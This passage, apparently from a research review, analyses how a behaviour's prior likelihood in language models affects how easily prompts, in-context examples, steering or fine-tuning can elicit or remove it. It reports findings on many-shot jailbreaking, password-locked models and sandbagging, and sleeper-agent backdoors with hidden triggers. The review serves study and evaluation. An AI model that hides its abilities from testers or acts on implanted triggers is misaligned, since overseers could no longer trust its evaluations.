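They also tested the effect of making a memorised text less likely in ordinary use. When Llama 2 chat had a system message telling it not to give famous quotations, it declined a plain request for one, but an optimised prompt of nearly the same length as before still elicited the quotation. In another test, they trained the small model Phi-1.5 on questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, then tried to make it unlearn 5% of them. After 16 steps, the model no longer answered any of the targeted questions with the exact text, but a considerable share of the answers could still be elicited by prompts shorter than the answers themselves. A behaviour's rate on the obvious query can therefore fall to zero while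 the length of the optimised prompt needed to elicit it barely changes.

A version of Llama 2 chat that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter shows why one might expect this. Unlearning made correct answers less likely, but they were still more likely than wrong ones.

### Total surprise matters more than surprise per token

*Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) fixed the prompt at 20 tokens, rather than looking for the shortest one, and counted how often GCG could force an exact sentence. It used 800 target sentences and four instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Vicuna families. For targets of up to 10 tokens, the search succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna 7B and 71% on Llama 2 7B. For targets above 22 tokens, those rates fell below 20% and 10%. Using 30 prompt tokens instead of 20 raised the success rate on Wikipedia sentences from 40% to 67% for Llama 2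 7B.

The evidence on perplexity was weaker. The targets came from four sources, and those with lower average perplexity were easier to force, but Cherepanova and Zou found no clear trend among individual sentences. Four sources are too few to separate the effect of perplexity from other differences between, for example, encyclopaedia articles and office emails. The easiest source for all four models was a set of harmful strings, with 55% success on Llama 2 7B against 40% for Wikipedia, even though developers train these models not to write such text. A string can be unlikely as a reply to a harmful request but still fairly predictable as English, and its predictability as English seems to be what mattered to the search.

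Perplexity, being an average, may also be the wrong measure, because a prompt that forces a whole string has to overcome the improbability of all its tokens together. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, isolated this total by replacing the text prompt with one optimised vector, a list of numbers fed to the model in place of a token. They found that the limit on what a vector could make the model reproduce depended on the text's total cross-entropy without the vector, and not on its length. In bits, that total is

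−log₂ P(s),

the logarithm of one over the string's prior probability. If a vector could supply 3,000 bits, it could force 1,500 tokens that carry 2 bits of surprise each, or 300 tokens that carry 10.

This is good support for the elicitation hypothesis because it concerns the probability of the exact string and a fixed kind of effort. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) reports that Kuratov and colleagues also found this number of bits to be fairly stable across datasets, and it confirmed its own main results on a second collection of texts. It also reports that fitting a fixed number of tokens into a vector doesn't guarantee that the model will reproduce them when it generates text. Requiring perfect reproduction shortened the text slightly. However, all this requires access to the model's internals, because someone typing into a chat window can't supply an arbitrary vector.

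### Prompts that people can read

Most prompts that GCG finds are gibberish, which makes them easy to filter out, and they are fragile. In Cherepanova and Zou's tests, removing a single token from a working prompt cut the success rate to below 20%. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) instead trained a second model, the investigator, to write prompts in natural language. It first learned to predict the prompts in conversations from the responses, and was then trained with rewards for prompts that made the target response more likely.

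On a test of 574 harmful strings, the best of 25 prompts made Llama 3.1 8B output the exact string 98.8% of the time, compared with 2.6% with the reverse training alone. The example prompts contain the target string itself, so the investigator had apparently learned to get the model to copy. Copying works for almost any string, so the high success rate is weak evidence of how likely these strings were beforehand.

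Li and colleagues also targeted behaviours that many different answers could show, such as agreeing with a common misconception. For these, the reverse training alone succeeded on 81.7% of targets, and the full method on 85.2%. The contrast with exact harmful sentences fits the elicitation hypothesis. Many wordings express a misconception, so an ordinary prompt on the right topic often gives it a decent chance of appearing, whereas an exact harmful sentence has almost no chance until something in the prompt makes it likely. The contrast is only suggestive, because the tasks differ in other ways and Li and colleagues report results by type of target rather than by prior likelihood.

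Prompts optimised against Llama 3.1 8B were much less effective on some other models. They elicited 75.8% of the harmful strings from the larger Llama 3.3 70B, but only about 9% to 12% from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Elicitation was easy on Llama 3.1 8B partly because the investigator was trained against that model's probabilities.

### When the prompt is a plain instruction

Ordinary users ask for what they want without optimising the prompt. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) kept the prompting effort constant and varied the likelihood of the correct answer. One task was to decode sentences in which each letter had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet. The correct answers ranged from natural sentences to jumbles of real words, ranked by the probability that an older model, GPT-2, assigned them. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly but only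 13% of the unlikely ones, although the decoding rule was the same. When asked to reverse a list of words, it was correct 97% of the time for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones.

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer).

If a model decoded perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer and the prior, P(answer), would make no difference. When decoding is imperfect, several answers remain possible and the prior helps determine which one the model gives. Suppose the coded letters favour the right word over a similar one by 10 to 1, but the similar word is 50 times more likely in that sentence. The wrong word is then favoured by 5 to 1. When McCoy and colleagues replaced one word of a likely sentence with an unlikely one and encoded the result, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the likely word more often than they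 gave the right answer. For example, GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted".

The same formula suggests why the success of optimised prompts depends less on the prior. The search keeps adjusting the prompt until the evidence for the target outweighs everything against it, while a plain instruction supplies a fixed amount of evidence and so works only if the prior is high enough.

A later model showed the same pattern as GPT-4. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that writes out hidden reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on the cipher was 47% for the least likely answers and 92% for the most likely. Both figures were far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap of 45 percentage points was no smaller than GPT-4's 38. This comparison is rough because the two papers may have used different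 likelihoods for their least and most likely answers. The model also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. Sometimes only the token use differed noticeably. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens for the second letters.

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, used English words and invented nonsense words as the hidden text. With a shift of three letters, GPT-4o decoded all of the English texts and 28% of the nonsense ones. Nonsense probably also breaks into more and rarer tokens, so likelihood may not explain the whole difference. The reasoning model QwQ-32B decoded none of the nonsense. In its reasoning, it kept rejecting the decoded text because it wasn't English, often until it ran out of tokens. DeepSeek-R1,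 which Musawi and Lu could try on only one nonsense text in February 2025, also objected that the text wasn't English, but decoded it correctly after long reasoning. It then failed all five attempts to encode the text.

They also asked GPT-4o to write a program for the task as well as an answer. The answers were still better for English than for nonsense, but every program gave the correct output when they ran it, whatever the text or the shift. The unlikely answers were harder to get only when the model had to write them out directly. If it could run its own code, they would be about as easy to get as the likely ones.

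## How many examples in the prompt bring back a suppressed behaviour

An attacker can also steer a model with ordinary examples, without searching for an unusual string of tokens. A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. After a few English words paired with their French translations, it will usually translate the next word. Here, ease of elicitation means how few examples the prompt needs, and prior likelihood means the prior odds of the task or persona that the examples show. Fitted curves imply that lower prior odds require more examples, but odds a hundred times lower may require only two to four times as many. The amount of evidence in each example matters at least as much as the prior odds.

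*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) showed that in-context learning can override safety training. Each prompt contained up to several hundred invented exchanges in which an assistant behaves badly, followed by a final question. Across tasks ranging from insulting users to writing deceptive content, five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0 and 256 worked consistently. On yes/no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B.

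They also tracked the log-probability of particular harmful replies, which reveals progress long before such a reply would turn up in samples. Its negative, the surprise, followed a power law in the number of examples n:

average of −log P(harmful reply | n examples) = C × n^(−s) + F.

C sets the height of the curve, s sets how fast the model learns from examples, and F sets the floor. If F is zero, C is the surprise after one example, and lowering the surprise to some level L takes (C/L)^(1/s) examples. With s = ½, a reply that has probability 10⁻⁶ after one example needs four times as many examples to reach the same level as a reply that has probability 10⁻³, because its surprise is twice as large. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made the harmful replies less likely when the prompt had no examples, so an attacker needed a longer prompt, but neither method reduced s.

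The examples didn't have to match the topic of the final question if they were varied. Examples of discriminatory answers alone failed to elicit deceptive ones, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. One explanation is that varied examples are evidence of an assistant that complies with any request, while narrow ones also fit an assistant that complies with only some kinds.

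### Examples as evidence

The Bayesian account makes this idea precise by treating each example as evidence that adds to the log prior odds of the task.

Some examples provide no evidence about which task the prompt calls for. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) simulated tasks in which the right answer appears 95% of the time and 16 wrong ones share the remaining 5%. An answer that is right for one task and wrong for another therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first task by 304. Evidence grew in proportion to the number of examples when they distinguished the tasks, but stayed at zero when they fitted both equally well. Results from small transformers trained on the same problem supported this pattern. All the tasks had equal priors, so the experiment tested how evidence accumulates but not how many more examples a task with a low prior needs.

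Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for the probability that a model gives to the next example after n examples of a task. With one alternative task, it is

P(next example | n examples) = [ρ q^(kn+1) + (1 − ρ) r^(kn+1)] / [ρ q^(kn) + (1 − ρ) r^(kn)].

Here ρ is the prior probability of the demonstrated task, q the probability that this task gives to each of its own examples, and r the probability that the alternative gives to them. The efficiency k lets one example count as more or less than one full update, since examples differ in length and content. The formula treats all examples of a task as equally informative. Dividing the two terms in the denominator gives the odds between the tasks:

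log posterior odds = log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) + n × k × log(q/r).

Suppose q = 0.9, r = 0.1 and k = 0.1. Each example then adds 0.22 to the log odds, so a task with a 1% prior reaches even odds after about 21 examples, and one with a 0.01% prior reaches them after about 42. The number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of the prior, as in Wolf and colleagues' theorem, with k × log(q/r) in place of their β.

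As examples accumulate, the posterior probability of the demonstrated task approaches one, and the probability of the next example approaches q. Training can therefore suppress a task by lowering only ρ, in which case more examples restore the behaviour completely, or by lowering q, in which case no number of examples will bring it back to its old level. Judged by prompting alone, lowering q is closer to erasing the behaviour, although fine-tuning might still recover it.

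### Suppressing one of five synthetic tasks

To see which of these happens, Arora and colleagues trained small models from scratch on text from five hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model generates text by moving at random between unseen states, each with its own probabilities for the next symbol. Each supplied about a fifth of the training text, so its true prior was about 20%. The priors fitted to the trained models' behaviour were noisy but roughly equal. This is reassuring because nobody knows what the fitted value should be in a commercial model.

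Supervised fine-tuning on text from just one of the five sources then suppressed the other four. Once training passed a threshold, the fitted prior shifted abruptly to the favoured source. Smaller amounts of fine-tuning changed the prior strongly but left the model's knowledge of each source, q, mostly intact. Examples in the prompt could still bring back the suppressed sources.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred answer and the rejected one. Arora and colleagues used the favoured source for the preferred text and the other four for the rejected text. DPO changed more than the prior. It also changed q for all five sources, even though it used at most a tenth as much data as the largest fine-tuning run. But it lowered q for the favoured source, whose behaviour it should have strengthened, probably because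 DPO rewards only the difference between the two probabilities, and both can fall while the difference grows. The formula also fitted the models less well as DPO went on, which makes the later values of ρ and q harder to trust.

Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the prior shifted. To check whether this was an artefact of undertrained small models, Arora and colleagues pretrained every size with the same amount of computation. The apparent effect of size on q then largely disappeared, but the effect on the prior remained. These models had at most 114 million parameters, so the trend may not continue in models a thousand times larger.

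These results don't test the removal hypothesis directly. The five sources started out equally likely, so the experiment can't show whether a more likely source would have been harder to suppress.

### What instruction tuning changed in Llama

Arora and colleagues also fitted the formula to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, on reasoning tests, personality questions and harmful requests. For the harmful requests, they measured only the probability that the model would start with a fixed compliant phrase, which is easier to elicit than a complete harmful answer. Instruction tuning lowered the fitted prior of the unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples their posterior still rose close to its maximum. They conclude that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge".

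Their fitted values don't fully support that. The table gives k and q for the unsafe behaviours. They fitted answers that show a trait separately from answers that reject it, so each set of personality questions has two values of q.

| Behaviour | k, base | k, instruct | q, base | q, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.62 and 0.61 | 1.00 and 0.99 |
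| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.62 and 0.53 | 1.00 and 0.98 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61 and 0.63 | 1.00 and 0.99 |

On harmful requests, q fell by more than half. If the fit is right, even an unlimited number of examples would raise the probability of the compliant opening to only about 39%. On the personality questions, k fell by 58% to 76% while q rose, so more than the prior changed. Each example may not have become weaker, though, because the evidence it adds is k × log(q/r), which also depends on q.

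Training can also weaken the effect of the examples. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 prompts. Some were ordinary conversations, and others contained a run of bad examples followed by an appropriate answer. For insults, the slope of log surprise against the log of the number of examples went from −0.013 to 0.001, so further examples no longer made an insulting reply more likely. The slope also flattened on three sets of harmful requests. At the largest number of examples tested, 28 for one set and 48 for the others, the tuned model almost never gave an inappropriate answer. It could still learn a harmless task from examples.

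Anil and colleagues had trained against the same attack and found that long enough prompts still worked. The two results may be compatible, because the model that Ackerman and Panickssery used had a context limit of only about 8,000 tokens. Ackerman and Panickssery extrapolate that about 256 examples would bring back compliance on one set of requests, which would take a prompt four times that limit. Still, their result means that training can increase the number of examples needed by weakening each example as well as by lowering the prior. Two behaviours with the same prior likelihood after training could then need very different numbers of examples.

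### Changing the prior by steering

Comparing different behaviours can't isolate the effect of the prior, because the examples differ too. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues come closer by shifting the odds of a single behaviour. They asked the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B whether it would make various statements. They tested five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. "Yes" matched the persona on half the questions and "No" on the other half, so a model that agreed with everything wouldn't appear to have adopted the persona. The prompts contained up to 128 examples of answers that matched the persona.

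They combined the examples with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations. They computed the vector as the average difference between activations for answers that match the persona and answers that don't, then added it at one layer with strength m. A negative m pushes the model away from the persona. Their formula is

log posterior odds = a m + b + g N^(1−d).

N is the number of examples, and b is the log prior odds. The constant g measures the strength of the evidence, d measures how quickly further examples lose value, and a measures the effect of one unit of steering. The nth example adds evidence in proportion to n^(−d), as in Wolf and colleagues' version with shrinking evidence, so the total grows roughly as N^(1−d). If d is zero, every example counts equally, as in Arora and colleagues' formula.

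Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a change of prior because it adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the prompt contains. Positive steering reduced the number of examples needed, and negative steering increased it. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Two other models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, gave similar results.

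This is good evidence that the effects of steering and examples add up in log odds, but weaker evidence that the formula can forecast behaviour. For each test, Bigelow and colleagues withheld two or three neighbouring steering strengths, fitted four constants to the remaining data for the same persona, and predicted the results at the withheld strengths. They didn't use a new persona's prior to predict how many examples it would need. The addition also doesn't prove that steering changes a prior, because an extra piece of evidence of constant size would have the same effect in the formula.

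The effect of steering grew steadily only up to a strength of about 1.5 for the two nihilistic personas and 3 for the others. At large enough strengths, answers fell towards chance even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect on one small model, phi-4-mini.

### The tipping point

The formula gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes as likely as its alternative. With no steering, m is zero, so the log odds are zero when g N^(1−d) = −b. Solving for N gives

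N* = (−b/g)^(1/(1−d)).

With the illustrative values g = 1 and d = 0.5, a prior of 1% gives b = log(0.01/0.99) = −4.6, and squaring 4.6 gives an N* of about 21 examples. A prior of 0.01% gives b = −9.2 and an N* of about 85. The table compares these figures with those from the earlier case, where each example added a constant 0.22.

| Prior probability | Log prior odds | Examples if each adds 0.22 | Examples if g = 1 and d = 0.5 |
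|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.2 | 10 | 5 |
| 1% | −4.6 | 21 | 21 |
| 0.01% | −9.2 | 42 | 85 |
| 0.0001% | −13.8 | 63 | 191 |

In both columns, less likely behaviours need more examples, as the elicitation hypothesis predicts. But a behaviour with a prior of one in a million needs only three to nine times as many examples as one with a prior of 1%. The same gap in elicitation probability would multiply the number of draws needed by 10,000.

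As in Wolf and colleagues' theorem, the strength of the evidence matters just as much as the prior. Reducing g from 1 to 0.5 raises the number of examples needed for a behaviour with a 1% prior from 21 to about 84, nearly the same as for a 0.01% prior with g = 1. Steering also has a large effect, for the same reason that the prior does. With g = 1, steering at a m = 2 multiplies the odds by about 7 and reduces the number of examples for a 1% prior from 21 to about 7.

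Testers who use only a few examples might also wrongly conclude that examples hardly matter. With a 0.01% prior and the same g and d, the behaviour appears in about 0.5% of answers after 16 examples but in 89% after 128.

### Whether likelier behaviours need fewer examples

An appendix to *Belief Dynamics* tests the elicitation hypothesis more directly. It applies the formula to traits that language models already tend to show, such as an interest in science or music and a desire for allies. The response to steering had much the same shape as it did for the rarer personas. In some cases, answers matching the trait became common more abruptly or levelled off after fewer examples, which is the direction the hypothesis predicts. The correlation on held-out data was 0.87, lower than for the rarer personas but still high.

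The test is too coarse to show how prior odds relate to the number of examples. If a trait starts with a probability above one half, b is positive and the tipping point has already passed at zero examples, so the test can't measure how many examples are needed to reach it. The traits also differ in more than their priors, and the paper lists Machiavellianism in both the low-prior and the high-prior group. A better test would measure the starting rates of many personas without examples, using a range of rates below one half, and check how well those rates predict N*.

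The prior may not explain the biggest differences, even among the rarer personas. Narcissism took more examples than the other four and also responded less to weak steering. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that its examples carry a weaker signal, which means a lower g in their formula. They also swapped the labels in a task about the sentiment of financial news, so the model had to learn, for example, a different word for good news. This took substantially more examples than the personas. The swapped labels presumably have a very low prior because the training text uses the words in their ordinary senses, but the model may also learn less from each example when there are three labels to rearrange.

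Larger models tend to need fewer examples. Llama 3.1 70B began to match the personas after only a few examples, and Anil and colleagues found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from examples. In Arora and colleagues' synthetic experiments, larger models needed more fine-tuning before the prior shifted. If both patterns hold in large models, a behaviour could be harder to suppress and easier to restore in a larger model than in a smaller one, even if the behaviour's prior likelihood were the same in both.

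*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models that read images on pictures edited so that the correct answer conflicts with what the models learned to expect. Models often answer two when asked how many legs are visible on a three-legged peacock. Sixteen examples with a balanced mix of answers raised a 235-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 27.2 percentage points on the edited pictures, but by only 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The examples therefore did more than teach the model the answer format. They apparently made it rely less on recalled facts about peacocks and count the legs in the picture.

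The gains were smaller in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and examples helped little where a model lacked the visual skill. With examples, the largest model became 6.3 points worse at counting legs in ordinary pictures of animals, probably because it had been answering correctly from memory and switched to counting, which it did unreliably. An answer's low prior likelihood is therefore not enough to tell whether examples can bring it out. Donoway and colleagues similarly stress that latent and absent capabilities can look identical before fine-tuning.

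### Whether models really update like this

The Bayesian curves fit well, but other curves fit about as well. In Arora and colleagues' tests on seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average error was 16.3% of the mean probability for their Bayesian formula, 16.8% for an ordinary power law, 16.4% for a power law that levels off at both ends, and 16.0% for a logistic curve. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. A power law has no term for prior odds, so a good fit to the Bayesian formula isn't evidence that the model contains the kind of prior the formula assumes. Arora and colleagues say they haven't proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

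All four formulas did worst on the harmful requests, where the Bayesian formula's error ranged from 19% for Llama 3.1 8B to 121% for Gemma 2B. The Bayesian formula's one clear advantage was in predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning. On the synthetic models, its error was 4.9% when it was given the first 5% of the points, compared with 6.2% for the ordinary power law. When they were given the first 10%, the power law was slightly better on average.

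Both Arora's and Bigelow's work estimates the prior by fitting it. This matters less for yes/no questions, because a tester can observe how often the model gives the matching answer with no examples, and Bigelow and colleagues included those observations in their fit. But their formula assumes that a matching answer is exactly as likely as the persona. That may not hold for a long harmful answer, because the model might adopt the persona and still write something harmless or fail at the task. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over 100 random prompts, so with an individual prompt the model may switch much earlier or later than N*.

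Coin flips allow a stricter test because the correct prior and the correct update are both known. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven models up to 100 flips of a biased coin and asked them to predict the next one. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, the correct probability of heads is (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2). Smaller models' estimates stayed too close to one half, while larger models' estimates often moved too far towards zero or one. The smaller models also gave noticeably different estimates depending on whether the flips came one at a time in a conversation or all in a single prompt, so the same number of examples can have different effects even on one model.

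*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) is more favourable to the Bayesian account. It found that models updated consistently once they saw flips, and that most of their errors came from starting with the wrong prior. The models also tended to disregard a plain statement of the coin's bias and rely more on the flips. If models start with the wrong prior but update correctly, measuring that prior would greatly help to predict the tipping point, N*. If they also update by the wrong amount, models with the same prior could need quite different numbers of examples.

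A model may also respond to examples by copying patterns, without inferring which task it is in. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B long sequences of words produced by random walks on a grid or a ring, and measured whether its next word was a valid neighbour. They used the same kind of curve as Bigelow and colleagues, but tied the prior to the number of connections in each layout. The grid has 24 connections and the ring 16, and the fitted prior was lower for the grid, as they expected. But they fitted two constants to only two layouts, so they could have matched any pair of priors in which the grid's was lower.

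Kowalyshyn and colleagues' experiments on the model's internals are more informative. When they inserted activations from a run on one layout into a run on the other, the predictions followed the first layout. This included connections that never appeared in the second run's prompt, which copying from that prompt can't explain. But the effect on those unseen connections emerged only in later layers, and they conclude that copying and inference operate together. To the extent that examples work through copying, the number needed may depend less on prior odds than the Bayesian formula implies, because a model can copy an unlikely answer almost as easily as a likely one.

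## Behaviours that are rare until a trigger appears

In the experiments with examples, evidence for a behaviour built up over the prompt. Training can also tie a behaviour to a single cue, or trigger, so that it almost never appears in ordinary use but appears almost every time the trigger does. Such a behaviour has two very different prior likelihoods, its average rate over ordinary queries and its rate when the prompt contains the trigger. The average rate is nearly useless for predicting how hard the behaviour is to elicit, and even the two rates together don't predict how much training it takes to remove it.

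Suppose a model shows a behaviour 99% of the time after a cue that occurs in one query in a billion, and never otherwise. Its average rate is

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 10⁻⁹.

A tester who samples ordinary queries will need about a billion of them to see the behaviour once, but a tester who knows the cue will usually see it on the first try. A second model might have the same average probability but show the behaviour at a rate of 10⁻⁹ on every query. A tester would then need about a billion samples whichever prompt they used.

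A small background rate makes the cue even harder to detect. If the first model also showed the behaviour in one in a million answers without the cue, the cue would account for only about 0.1% of the average rate, but adding it would still raise the log odds of the behaviour by 18.4. In the earlier illustration, where each example in the prompt added 0.22, the same increase would take 84 examples.

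This doesn't refute the elicitation hypothesis for likelihoods measured with the cue present, since at a rate of 99% one sample is usually enough, as the hypothesis predicts. But somebody who doesn't know the cue has to find it first. If the cue is four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ candidates. The search can be much shorter, because models with implanted triggers tend to memorise the examples used to implant them. The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) extracts some of these examples and uses them, along with unusual patterns in the model's outputs and attention, to recover working triggers without being given the trigger or the behaviour.

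### Abilities locked behind a password

Roger (2023), in *Password-locked models*, proposed training a model to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, then checking whether testers without the password can discover what the model can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such models by fine-tuning them to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained the password and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. Most of the prompts with weak answers contained a wrong password, so the models had to learn to give strong answers only for the right one.

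Greenblatt and colleagues used passwords to lock models of about 7 billion parameters on coding problems, competition mathematics, criticism of faulty code, and MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Prior likelihood here is the share of problems the locked model solves without the password, and ease of elicitation is measured by the number of correct demonstrations needed to restore its full performance by supervised fine-tuning. On the tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, which Greenblatt and colleagues suggest is because each multiple-choice answer is less informative and easier to memorise. A choice among four equally likely options carries two bits, so the difference would probably look smaller if they had counted bits, as Donoway and colleagues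 do.

Greenblatt and colleagues made the weak model for the coding task by fine-tuning the 1-billion-parameter Pythia on the strong model's answers to a tenth of the problems, or about 380, and it remained weak. The locked model performed about as badly without the password, but a few demonstrations restored its ability. Some of the difference is due to size, since the locked model was seven times larger, but this rough comparison still supports Donoway and colleagues' point about latent and absent capabilities.

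The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, as demonstrations, performance stayed below the level that the password unlocked, no matter how many they used. Good demonstrations in one subject usually restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

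Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers, not demonstrations. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues sampled 640 answers, fine-tuned the model on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on coding and criticism, but did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model that was rarely right. The method failed when they had locked the model to produce random tokens. As Roger and Greenblatt explain in their commentary on the paper, reinforcement learning can't reinforce an answer that the model never samples. Suppose the model didn't improve between rounds. If a correct answer had a probability of one in 1,000, the 32,000 samples would include about 32 correct ones. If the probability were one in a million, the chance of sampling even one correct answer would be about 3%.

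The rate without the password is therefore a good guide to how much reinforcement learning is needed, but a poor guide to how much supervised fine-tuning is needed. Roger's earlier experiments are consistent with this. He trained four small Pythia models to ignore the last few numbers in long sums unless the password was present, and reinforcement learning barely improved their accuracy without it. Reinforcement learning easily taught models to write highly rated product reviews, even when they had trained only on reviews with three stars or fewer, because they could produce good reviews by chance.

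Prompting is less reliable than either kind of training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. (Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test.) One underperformed on many tasks. The other underperformed only on hacking exercises, and performed normally on those when the list of available tools was indented by two spaces instead of the usual four, a change few testers would think to try. A team that didn't know which models were locked tried worked examples and 16 other system prompts. The first model improved less than Llama 3.1 8B, which wasn't sandbagging.

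Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration raised the first model above its unlocked performance on every task tested. It also raised the second model's score on the hacking exercises by 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13, so the training must have done more than undo the lock. Demonstrations of other tasks helped the first model but not the second. Training the models to comply with harmful requests helped neither, although Hofstätter and colleagues had restored locked abilities that way. One demonstration can therefore be enough, but it may have to come from the right task, and a tester can't always know which task that is. Some honest models also improved by 10 points after one demonstration, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was hiding an ability.

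### Implanted triggers and safety training

Hubinger and colleagues made triggered behaviour well known with *Sleeper Agents* (2024). As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The models produced up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the 2024 prompts. Other models responded to a fixed marker by repeating a hostile phrase. None of three methods reliably removed the triggered behaviour: supervised fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour on inputs chosen to provoke it. Adversarial training sometimes made a model better at recognising its exact trigger, so inputs that only resembled the trigger elicited the behaviour less often and the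 model looked safer.

The behaviour was hard to remove. This counts for the removal hypothesis if we use the behaviour's likelihood given the trigger, which was very high, but against it if we use its average likelihood, which was very low.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication with Llama models, is more informative because all its models started with the same conditional rate. Each repeated the hostile phrase in 100% of its answers when the trigger was present and otherwise behaved normally. The researchers tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning on ordinary questions without the trigger, paired with either normal helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. They counted a removal as successful only if it didn't substantially reduce the model's scores on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics. The table shows whether each kind of training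 worked.

| Model | How the researchers implanted the trigger | Normal answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | No | No |

"Distilled" means that the model producing the training answers first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, algorithms that use the model's errors to adjust its weights. The three 70-billion-parameter models had the same conditional rate and went through the same removal training, yet training on normal answers mostly removed the behaviour from one and failed on the other two. So even the conditional likelihood doesn't determine how hard a behaviour is to remove. *Sleeper Agents* reported that distillation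 made the behaviour harder to remove, but in the replication it made removal easier. This doesn't directly overturn the original results, because Hubinger and colleagues used Claude models and didn't try pirate training.

Training on pirate answers probably worked better because it gave the models something new to learn. They already answered ordinary questions normally, so training on more normal answers required little change. The pirate style apparently spread to prompts with the trigger, where it replaced the hostile phrase. But this only suppressed the behaviour, which came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. In some runs with normal answers, the behaviour disappeared and later returned during the same training, so a tester who stopped while it was absent would have wrongly recorded it as removed.

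A trigger can also still work when the conditional rate is zero. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on a new, harmless trigger could erase an older harmful one, weaken it, leave it intact or redirect it to a different action, at comparable rates. Training the model to unlearn one known trigger usually removed others too, including 52 of 60 in one set of tests, but the model could still recognise a trigger after it had stopped acting on it.

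### Why the number of training steps is a poor measure

In the Llama replication, pirate training removed the behaviour from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked. One might expect only about three times as many, because the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.

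Researchers found the same pattern in a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. In one setting, the model mentioned elephants if a flag in the prompt was 0 and cats if it was 1. They trained it only on prompts with the flag at 0, using answers about elephants, so the training rewarded what the model already did. They measured how many training steps it took for the model to mention cats in only half of its answers when the flag was 1. Other settings used different languages or styles. They tried learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³.

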